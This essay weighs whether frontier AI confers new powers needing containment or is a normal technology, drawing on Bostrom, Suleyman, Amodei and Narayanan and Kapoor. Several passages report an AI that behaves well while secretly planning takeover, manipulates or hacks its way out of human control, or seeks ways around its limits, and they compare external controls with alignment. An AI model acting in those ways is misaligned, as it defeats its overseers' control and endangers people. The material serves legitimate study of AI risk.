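# Does frontier AI give people and states new powers that must be contained, or is it an ordinary tool?

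## What the two descriptions of AI claim

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, a few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The models write software, answer questions in most sciences and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Which models count as frontier changes with every release, and governments set different thresholds. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) will use a secret benchmark to set the threshold, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

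The first description holds that frontier AI gives whoever has it, or the AI system itself, abilities different in kind from those of any earlier technology, and that governments must therefore restrict access to it. The second holds that AI is like electricity and the internet, in that its effects arrive as people adopt it and societies can manage them with the kinds of control they already have. The best-known statement of the second description is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

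### The terms

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tests it. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and it requires access, resources and other people's permission as well as capability. A model may be able to write a correct payment instruction, but it has no power to move money until a bank connects it to an account.

Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. It depends on the person as much as on the model. Suppose novices complete a laboratory procedure 5% of the time with textbooks and a search engine, and 15% of the time when they also have a model, while trained technicians go from 90% to 92%. The model triples the novices' success rate, a gain of ten percentage points, but adds only two points to the technicians'. A model that only repeats information available in any library may do very well on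 an exam but give no uplift.

In this dispute, a "superpower" is an ability that AI gives to a person, a state or itself, and that they could not have gained through any amount of ordinary effort with earlier tools.

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who wrote in 1995 that such a technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity meets all three criteria. None of them concerns danger, so a technology can fit the definition and also give someone a superpower.

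Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats it as the last of four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion then raises the level of adoption across society, sometimes only after firms have reorganised and laws have changed. A free chatbot is available to everybody on its first day, but it has diffused only when people have changed how they work.

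Containment means limiting the spread or use of a capability by restricting who can build, obtain or run it. Examples include export controls on chips and releasing a model only to vetted customers. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "nonproliferation", a word from nuclear arms control. (Some of the literature on AI safety uses "containment" more narrowly, for confining a single running AI system so that it cannot act on the outside world.) Resilience means reducing the harm a capability can do, without restricting the capability itself, by strengthening its targets and the means of recovery. Against fraudulent email, containment would limit who can use a model that writes persuasive messages, while resilience would mean better mail filters, browser warnings and staff training. Containment is hardest with open-weight models, because their developers publish the parameters and cannot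 recall the copies people have downloaded, which anyone with enough hardware can run or alter.

### The two positions

The case for containment draws heavily on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about how an AI system far more capable than people might threaten them, and Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023), about powerful technologies that spread too widely. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) sets out the premises without endorsing the whole case. AI systems could enter recursive self-improvement, in which they build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next, until their capabilities escape human control. Capabilities could spread so quickly that standards, regulation and even international agreements fail to restrain anyone. AI agents could plan and act in the open world toward ends that people do not share. The nearest precedent is nuclear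 technology, where the same knowledge serves peaceful and destructive purposes and some failures are irreversible. AI is even harder to contain, since fission requires rare materials and complex plants, while a model spreads easily once someone has released its parameters. If these premises are right, control has to come before the capabilities spread.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and argues that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. It also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not imply that AI matters little. The essay rejects treating AI as "akin to a separate species". It applies its view to both current AI and the foreseeable future, and predicts that transformative economic and social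 effects will take decades. It recommends building resilience and rejecting nonproliferation, which it argues concentrates power and leaves societies more fragile. The essay presents all this as the median outcome, attaches no probabilities to it, and leaves out military AI.

A person can accept some of those three parts without the others. Someone may accept the description of today's systems but doubt the prediction, or accept that the economy will change slowly but still want to restrict a model that helps with one particular weapon. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the causal claim that a long chain of events separates gains in capability from effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, they argue, so people have many points at which to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI improved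 itself. They also call the claim very weak and say it strikes many readers as close to a tautology. That description is fair, but it means the claim is too weak to justify the policy on its own. A supporter of containment can agree that harm arises at deployment and still argue that access is the easiest point at which to intervene. Rejecting nonproliferation requires further premises about how well restrictions work and what harm they do.

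### A quarrel about history

Much of the disagreement is about how technological change works in general. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts the participants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much certainty its members claim. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge was a strong transformationalist because he thought this transformation was inevitable. Bostrom counts as a weak one because he thought it was likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible.

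The inventor Ray Kurzweil's argument illustrates how little such views rest on the machines themselves. He grants that each technology grows fast and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that each technology builds on the last and the next curve is steeper, so progress as a whole stays exponential. This is a theory of history, and no test of a present-day model could confirm or refute it. Fisher and Severini find a forerunner in the American historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

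Their diagnosis fits the long-range forecasts best. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor less well, because they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely and dispute only the consequences. Some of the dispute can also be tested against evidence. Makrehchi proposes watching whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes predictions that could prove wrong, but expresses doubt that evidence will ever reconcile the two worldviews.

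### Four questions in one

The question of whether AI is a superpower or a tool involves at least four separate questions, including how much AI adds to what people could already do and who gets the new ability. An ability that only three governments have changes the balance of power between states, while one that anyone can download for free is a problem for every police force.

A third question is how fast the effects arrive. Productivity rises slowly because millions of people have to change how they work, whereas a crime needs only one person to adopt the technology. Evidence that diffusion takes decades is therefore little help in predicting how soon the first serious misuse might come.

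The last question is whether existing kinds of control are enough. By this, people who call AI ordinary usually mean product liability, policing and safety inspection, but export controls and arms treaties are existing kinds of control too.

Believing that AI will be very powerful does not commit someone to containing it, as the US government's position shows. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that many people believe the technology could become bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, and that whoever wins it wins. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control, as reported in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Both men expect AI to have large effects but oppose containment,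 at least at the international level. They are not indifferent to risk, as Kratsios pointed to government testing of new models and to existing law enforcement powers.

Makrehchi proposes a different mixture. He would govern most uses of AI with standards, audits and liability, as societies govern other technologies, and reserve capability thresholds, staged release and shutdown mechanisms for extreme cases.

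### The official American name

In the same speech, Trump announced that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when the president complained that he could not stand the word "artificial". The White House issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026, and federal agencies have since written "SI" instead of "AI".

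The new name does not settle any of the four questions. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, uses "super intelligence" for exactly what an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A program that recommends films would qualify. Researchers use the term for AI that outdoes people at every conceivable task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warned of the confusion. The order also gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. If Congress adopted a definition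 that required a minimum level of capability, the term would indicate something about what a system can do.

The name "super intelligence" is currently a poor guide to what a model can do. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices issued a statement on what "super intelligence" models can do against the codes that protect digital communications, The Paypers reported. They urged faster upgrades but concluded that the recent advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to those codes, a phrase quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

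### What "qualitatively new" can mean

Trump's order contains one substantive claim, that AI lets Americans "achieve what was previously impossible". People who call AI's abilities qualitatively new may mean this or one of two other things, and each of the three claims needs different evidence.

In the most demanding sense, a new power is the ability to do something no one could do before, whatever their skill or budget. AI may have shown such an ability in mathematics, where CBS News noted that models have recently solved century-old problems. These results show that no one had solved the problems before, but it is harder to establish that more mathematicians could not have solved them with another twenty years. An ability that is new in this sense would worry defenders most, because nobody has practiced resisting it.

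AI may also let many people do what only experts could do before. The ability already exists, but it is new to the person who gains it. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Brett Leatherman, an assistant director of the FBI, warned that AI helps middling criminals approximate the capability of nation-states. He was speaking at a security company's conference, and a warning is weaker evidence than a measurement. Stronger evidence would measure uplift, meaning how much AI improves what non-experts can do, and check whether they still lack something other than knowledge, such as materials or access. Defenders have at least met the experts' methods before, though from far fewer attackers.

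AI may instead do at great scale what people used to do by hand. A swindler can read one victim's social media pages and write a convincing letter in an afternoon. Software that does this for a hundred thousand victims overnight uses the same method. Whether this is a new power depends on who has it, since a state could have hired ten thousand clerks to write the letters but a gang of four could not. The relevant measures are the cost of each attempt and the number of attempts one person can run at once, because many defences work only while the attacker's labour is scarce.

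## The argument that AI confers new powers

The argument that AI confers new powers has two versions, depending on who gains them. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom attributes the powers to an AI system that acts for itself. Other writers, and Bostrom in later work, worry about the powers AI gives the people who use it. The two versions need different premises and lead to opposite conclusions about whether the danger grows or shrinks as more people get the same AI.

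### Powers of the AI itself

In chapter 6 of the book, Bostrom asks which abilities an AI would need to take control of the world. He names six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists them with their uses.

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
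| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning the money to pay for a takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a much stricter sense than the one used so far. An untrained person who breaks into a hospital's network with a model's help has gained a superpower in the looser sense, but neither the person nor the model comes near Bostrom's standard. His standard is also relative, so an AI that can break into any computer loses its superpower once enough defenders have equally good systems.

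*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, attributes the abilities to the AI itself, whoever uses it. Its premise is that a "seed" superintelligence, an early system that can improve itself, has the means to control every resource on earth, including people. Two further premises about motive are that intelligence does not determine a system's goals and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources.

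The AI would not have to start with all six superpowers, because some of them can produce the others. A system that excels at AI research but handles people badly could give itself better social skills. Intelligence amplification is the most direct route, but a participant in the reading group pointed out that an AI with a talent for manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it. So on Bostrom's account, a model that does poorly in five of the six areas could still be dangerous if it excels in one that leads to the rest. In his takeover scenario, researchers build a system that gradually takes over its own improvement and acquires the superpowers it lacks. It then plans in secret while behaving well, and acts openly only at the end.

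The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the inference from intelligence to power in a review that the reading group's guide quotes. Bostrom reasons that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people their enormous physical power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before human beings appeared had no such effect. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, which has a far smaller brain but is not under the elephant's control.

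Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answers part of this objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He concedes that an AI has no body but argues that it could take over self-driving cars and other existing robots, and could manipulate or pay people. Many people already carry out the wishes of someone they have never met. This explains how an AI could act without hands, but it explains less well how one could act without permission, since an AI that pays people needs money and an account that nobody freezes.

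Bostrom's critics also complain that he uses the word "intelligence" loosely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that *Superintelligence* contains three different conceptions of it: the ability to do most human mental tasks, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. The takeover scenario depends mainly on skill at planning. Passing exams in forty subjects shows a model's breadth, so it is weaker evidence for the scenario than it first appears.

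Amodei accepts that a sufficiently capable AI could take over the world but disputes the theory that it would inevitably try. He thinks this theory assumes a machine with one narrow goal, whereas he reports that real models pick up a range of humanlike motives from their training text. He worries instead that developers control these systems poorly, and that some of the many strange behaviours the systems already show could turn out to be both persistent and destructive.

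### Powers of the person who uses it

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, puts people at the centre. *The Coming Wave* is about AI and synthetic biology together, and about how to contain the consequences when individuals and small groups gain far more power, as a review published by NDU Press (2025) explains. Suleyman gives four reasons why containment is hard:

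- *Asymmetry*: a few people with cheap tools can do harm that is very expensive to defend against. A single engineered pathogen could start a pandemic.
- *Hyper-evolution*: the technologies improve very fast, helped by falling costs.
- *Omni-use*: the same system serves so many purposes that a ban on the harmful ones is likely to hit the useful ones too.
- *Autonomy*: the systems increasingly act without a person directing each step.

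Electricity also improved rapidly and has many uses. These traits are close to two of the criteria for a general-purpose technology, and Suleyman accepts the comparison. He counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies and calls this wave the twenty-fifth, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a journal of the US Air Force's university. The claim that this wave is different in kind therefore depends mostly on asymmetry and autonomy.

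His example of asymmetry comes from the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to SuperSummary's summary, software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fitted small explosives to drones, destroyed vehicles and a supply base, and forced Russian troops to retreat. The episode is good evidence that cheap consumer technology can help a small group against a large one. But according to the reader's notes *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging*, Suleyman also claims that the new technologies shift power from defence to offence. The example counts against that claim, because the volunteers were defending their country.

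Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the most careful version of the argument about users. It starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

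Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and he could not have persuaded them to keep quiet without telling them why. A government that banned nuclear physics would have had to close university departments, and the people it dismissed would have tried to guess the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people could still have found broken glass almost anywhere. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. In reality only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom attributes that partly to treaties and largely to the luck that physics makes the weapons hard to build.

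He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities like this, and that they will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He describes a present world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law in secret, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He calls those few the "apocalyptic residual".

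Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and adds that nobody has grounds to be confident it is false. His paper is about technology in general, and its main real-world example is synthetic biology. AI appears chiefly as a policing tool that watches everyone for signs of an attack. The hypothesis supports a conclusion about frontier AI only if someone can show that AI makes mass destruction easy.

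Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", say 50 million AI workers who outdo Nobel Prize winners and obey whoever rents them. He then takes up the computer scientist Bill Joy's argument from a quarter of a century earlier that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the world has been fairly safe because few people have the ability.

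Amodei adds that the ability and the motive to kill many people may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a career to lose. There are highly educated killers, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent letter bombs for years, but a typical mass murderer has no training in virology. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving people who want to kill the abilities of a virologist. Beyond supplying facts, the model would act like technical support, answering questions and diagnosing failures over weeks or months. Whether current models provide this help must be determined by measuring uplift.

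Giving everyone the best models would increase the danger of mass destruction, because every additional user is another person who might cause it. But it would reduce the danger of someone using Bostrom's six superpowers to take control of the world, because that depends on being stronger than everyone else. Amodei makes the same distinction when he explains why he fears the largest actors for seizing power and the smallest for causing destruction.

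### Counting the willing and able

Beneath the argument about users lies a short multiplication:

dangerous actors = population × share willing × share able

If one person in a million were willing to commit mass murder, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 such people. If one in 10,000 of them were able to do it, the expected number of dangerous actors would be 0.8. If AI raised the able share to one in 100, the expected number would be 80. If people's circumstances are independent of each other, the chance that at least one person is both willing and able would rise from 55% to near certainty.

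These inputs are illustrative. The share of people willing is a guess that follows Bostrom, who finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could and that no punishment would deter them. The shares of people able are round numbers. In this calculation, a hundredfold rise in the share able produces a hundredfold rise in the number of dangerous people, even if nobody becomes more malicious. How reliable this result is depends on three assumptions.

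The multiplication assumes that **willingness and ability are independent**, so it applies the general population's rate of ability to willing people. If Amodei is right that the two are negatively correlated, the multiplication overstates the number of willing and able people before AI and may understate the proportional increase AI causes. Suppose willing people are one-tenth as likely as others to be able. The expected number before AI is then 0.08 instead of 0.8. If AI removes the difference in ability, the number afterwards is still 80, which is a thousandfold increase instead of a hundredfold one.

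However, AI may remove only part of the difference. Amodei calls this the best objection to his view. A project that takes months requires patience, which most disturbed people lack even with expert help. A biological attack may also infect the attacker, and it does not fit the military fantasies of many violent people. If these traits keep the willing ten times less able than others, the number after AI is 8. Amodei replies that motives change and that ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were.

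A formula that counts isolated individuals also fails to account for groups, which can recruit the ability that their most violent members lack. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas. One of its senior members, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University.

**The calculation assumes that every attempt succeeds.** Aum Shinrikyo also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola and failed, despite Endo's training. A fuller calculation would multiply the number of able people by the share who try and the share of attempts that work. If a quarter of the 80 able people try and one attempt in ten works, two attacks succeed.

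How much harm a given number of attackers can do depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two weapons, each of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, but if it were a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

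Bostrom expects little from making people less murderous. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to attack would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. He treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 7.5% of a range four powers wide, while a hundredfold change in ability covers half the range. This is a reason to concentrate on ability, but it depends on his assumption that the powers of ten are equally likely.

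The share of people willing to carry out such attacks may not stay fixed either. Amodei observes that mass murderers copy one another. Serial killings were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common later, and he knows of no technological change that explains the shift. A type of attack that nobody has tried may attract almost nobody until one attempt succeeds and others imitate it.

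**Defences stand still.** The multiplication assumes that only attackers have AI, but defenders will use it too. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close again when protective technology catches up. Amodei thinks that this may happen with computer attacks but is pessimistic about biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise quickly. Some defences have stood still. In an MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order supplied a sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

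A developer's safeguards also reduce the share of people able to build a weapon, because someone who could build one with an unrestricted model may fail with one that refuses to help. This reduction lasts only while the safeguards hold and no unrestricted model of equal ability is available.

### Is the threat overstated?

The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly finds that Suleyman overstates the threat from AI and synthetic biology and proposes containment measures he admits are unrealistic. The second criticism, if correct, is a reason to doubt the policy, but it does not make the danger smaller.

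In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to mass destruction that is easy to carry out, and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it. Joy wrote in 2000 that the world was on the cusp of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", and no individual has since caused a catastrophe of the kind he feared, which gives Hanson some support. Amodei himself finds Joy too pessimistic. But very few people had the ability to cause such a catastrophe during those years, so their record is weak evidence about a period in which many do. Hanson and Bostrom differ mainly over the burden of proof. Bostrom thinks that a danger nobody can rule out deserves preparation, while Hanson gives more weight to the drawbacks of preparing.

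The literary and digital scholar James O'Sullivan objects instead that the people who raise the alarm profit from it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, he observes that the loudest warnings come from those who are building the systems. He argues that a company claiming to be making humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation without steady profits. It can also present itself as the only responsible guardian of a dangerous technology and draw attention away from harm that AI already does, for instance to warehouse workers when software tracks their every movement. He dismisses Anthropic's emphasis on safety as theatre.

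O'Sullivan supports the charge with the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while members of the board resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company abandoned its talk of saving humanity as soon as it conflicted with making money. This is a fair reading of how much a safety mission counted against commercial pressure, but it is not evidence about what AI can do.

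The charge of commercial self-interest only partly fits Amodei's essay. He asks for laws that bind his own company, and he says the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. The California and New York transparency laws he supports exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million, so they burden Anthropic and spare its smallest competitors. A firm that only wanted to shut out newcomers would not want that exemption. But he also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's rivals, and a reputation for caution helps Anthropic sell its models.

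People without a product to sell have given the same warnings. Joy published his 15 years before OpenAI was founded, and Bostrom was an academic at Oxford. Some insiders gave up their positions. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

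O'Sullivan's partial answer is that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, have paid for much of the research on AI risk and helped its supporters into government posts. If so, academic warnings are less independent than they look. But this does not explain why someone would risk his own shares. Resignations are good evidence that people mean what they say, but people who have worked in the same laboratories may sincerely share the same mistakes.

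O'Sullivan grants that the theorists of superintelligence clarified real questions about control and long-term risk, and that their ideas are worth engaging with. Most of what he writes is directed against the prediction of a godlike machine. The argument about users requires only a model that can guide an ordinary person through a difficult and destructive task, not a godlike machine. An outside laboratory can test for that ability without taking the developer's word.

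## The argument that AI is a tool people use

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they still expect people to stay in control. They give their reasons in the second part of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Written out as premises and conclusions, the argument is:

1. AI's effect on the world depends on power and not on intelligence.
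2. People owe their power mainly to technology, since their biology has barely changed.
3. AI is one more technology, so the people who use it gain its abilities.
4. AI should therefore be compared with people using AI, and it will not be much more capable than they are.
5. An AI system needs access to gain power, and people can limit its access by ordinary means such as restricted permissions, audits and automatic stops.
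6. People can therefore keep control even if nobody can guarantee that the AI shares their aims.

The fourth step combines an inference with a prediction. Even if people using AI are the right comparison, the prediction about who does better still needs testing, and the result may differ from task to task.

### Power instead of intelligence

People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and say that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. Bostrom traced human power to a fairly small increase in brain size. Both can be right, because people needed their brains to invent the tools. If AI is like a tool, improving it makes its owner more powerful, but if it can invent tools, as a brain does, it could become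 powerful itself, provided it can also build and use what it invents.

The two authors also deny that anyone can place different species, or AI systems, on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people, finds this unhelpful. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) borrows a joke from a 2017 paper that "proves" by the same reasoning that no machine can be larger than a person. Size also has several dimensions, so it is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is. Likewise, the group argues, Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew even though nobody can rank him against Einstein.

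This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it barely weakens the rest of the argument, and the group itself is unsure how much it matters. Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to discuss arbitrarily capable systems under another name. Their case depends on what such systems could do to the world, which a ranking by intelligence does not settle.

### Where each side intervenes

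They draw the danger as a chain with two arrows:

capability → power → loss of control

A capable system might first acquire enough power to cause a catastrophe, and then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step once a system is sufficiently capable, so they try to prevent the second. They study alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment too unreliable to be the main defence and want to keep capable systems from becoming powerful. In their later guide, they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power are external to it and should be, so that the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

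The first arrow is a real obstacle in the takeover stories, which often skip the question of who gave the machine its access. But the two arrows are less independent than they look in the diagram. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one advanced system in ten would act against its users' interests if it could, and one in ten obtains enough power to do serious damage. If the two are unrelated, one system in a hundred is dangerous, and halving either share halves the danger, so both are worth working on. But a system whose aims differ from its users' aims may search for ways around its limits, while a well-behaved system has no reason to. If half of the badly behaved systems obtained power, five systems in a hundred would be dangerous. A control that works on obedient systems may therefore give a false idea of how well it would work on the others.

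### People using AI

Anyone with an AI system can match its performance by accepting every answer it gives. In that sense, no AI can outperform people using it, however capable it becomes. The comparison is informative only where the person improves on the system's answer.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. For years these teams had an edge over programs playing alone, but by around 2013 the human partner no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human player can now hardly do better than defer to the machine.

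They think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation, which most work does not. When a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. They predict that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real tasks. In persuasion and forecasting world events, for example, they think trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

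Speed does not explain every case, however. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein, surpassed specialists who had had decades to work on the problem. The AI Futures Project also asks why the best humans should mark the limit of what is possible. In many fields, people have broken records that looked final, often with better methods or tools. This is a reason not to assume that the limit is at the human level, although it does not show how far above that level the limit is in any given field.

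Biologists who use AlphaFold rely on it to predict protein structures, but they still choose which proteins to study and test the results in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, much as factory workers moved from doing the work by hand to running the machines. They give the example of truck drivers, who also inspect the vehicle, secure the load and deal with paperwork, and would still have most of those tasks if AI did the motorway driving.

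But people who use an AI can match its performance without controlling it. A hospital pharmacist, for example, might check the doses an AI system recommends. At first she catches its mistakes. Later the system makes fewer mistakes than she does, her corrections do more harm than good on average, and the hospital asks her to stop making them. The pharmacist and the system together now perform as well as the system alone, which is all the comparison requires, but she can no longer tell a brilliant recommendation from a harmful one. The fourth step of the argument could therefore be true in every profession without giving much support to the sixth.

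People cannot count on a misbehaving AI to help restrain itself, so they need a different AI to supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to work because progress in AI also improves the detection of deception, and because the people in charge can examine a system's internal workings. How well this works depends on whether the supervising system is nearly as capable as the one it watches and whether they share faults.

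### Ordinary means of control

Suppose a company uses an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, to pay its suppliers. The agent can see unpaid invoices but not personnel files, and can pay only suppliers already in the company's records. Security engineers call this restricted access "least privilege". A circuit breaker stops all payments once the day's total passes £50,000. The company holds each payment for 24 hours so that someone can reverse it, and an accountant audits a sample every month. Nobody has to know why the agent does what it does. Whether it misreads an invoice or is tricked by a fraudster, the company loses at most £50,000 a day, as long as the limits hold.

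The Knight First Amendment Institute essay places such methods between the extremes of trusting a model's training to make it behave and having a person approve every action, which loses most of the benefit of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that companies requiring approval for every action will either approve actions without really checking them or lose out to less careful competitors. They also list other methods, including AI systems that judge proposed actions before anyone carries them out, and simple, reliable systems that supervise more capable ones.

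They trust markets to make AI safer to a large extent, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Self-driving cars are their main evidence. Waymo, which they describe as cautious and open about safety, leads the industry. Uber, with its notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. But regulators took that licence away, so the example is better evidence for markets backed by regulators than for markets alone. They also describe social media as a case where markets did not reward safety. It is obvious who is at fault when a car hits someone, whereas researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms have done to society, and the companies faced few consequences.

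The AI Futures Project agrees that control is an important part of safety while AI is near the human level, but doubts that it will be enough for very capable systems later. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. Good passwords stop everyone else, and nothing stops Mossad. The project argues that ordinary computer security works because defenders know who their friends are and face enemies with limited resources. Intelligence agencies cannot assume either, so they also check whether their own staff are loyal, and alignment is the equivalent check for an AI system.

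The analogy to an intelligence service clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it assumes an adversary that is already powerful. An intelligence service is dangerous because it has money, staff and legal protection, which a capable AI would first have to acquire. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people should stop an AI before it acquires them. The AI Futures Project would answer that an AI able to look for a way past every barrier could succeed if people left even one unguarded.

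Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations would notice a badly behaved system early. A robot that ran red lights or stole paperclips when sent to get some "as quickly as possible" would never be given a more responsible job. One objection is that a system might behave well only until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and call deception an engineering problem for developers to solve. They classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero, as astronomers' measurements did for an asteroid that seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the earth.

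The AI Futures Project rejects this category. Its members point out that Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a firmer kind of risk, although forecasters disagree widely about that too, with the middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 running from 16% to 40%. They also recall that in early 2020 some people dismissed a pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. Both objections are fair, because a risk that research might later rule out is still a risk until then.

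### What the two camps agree on

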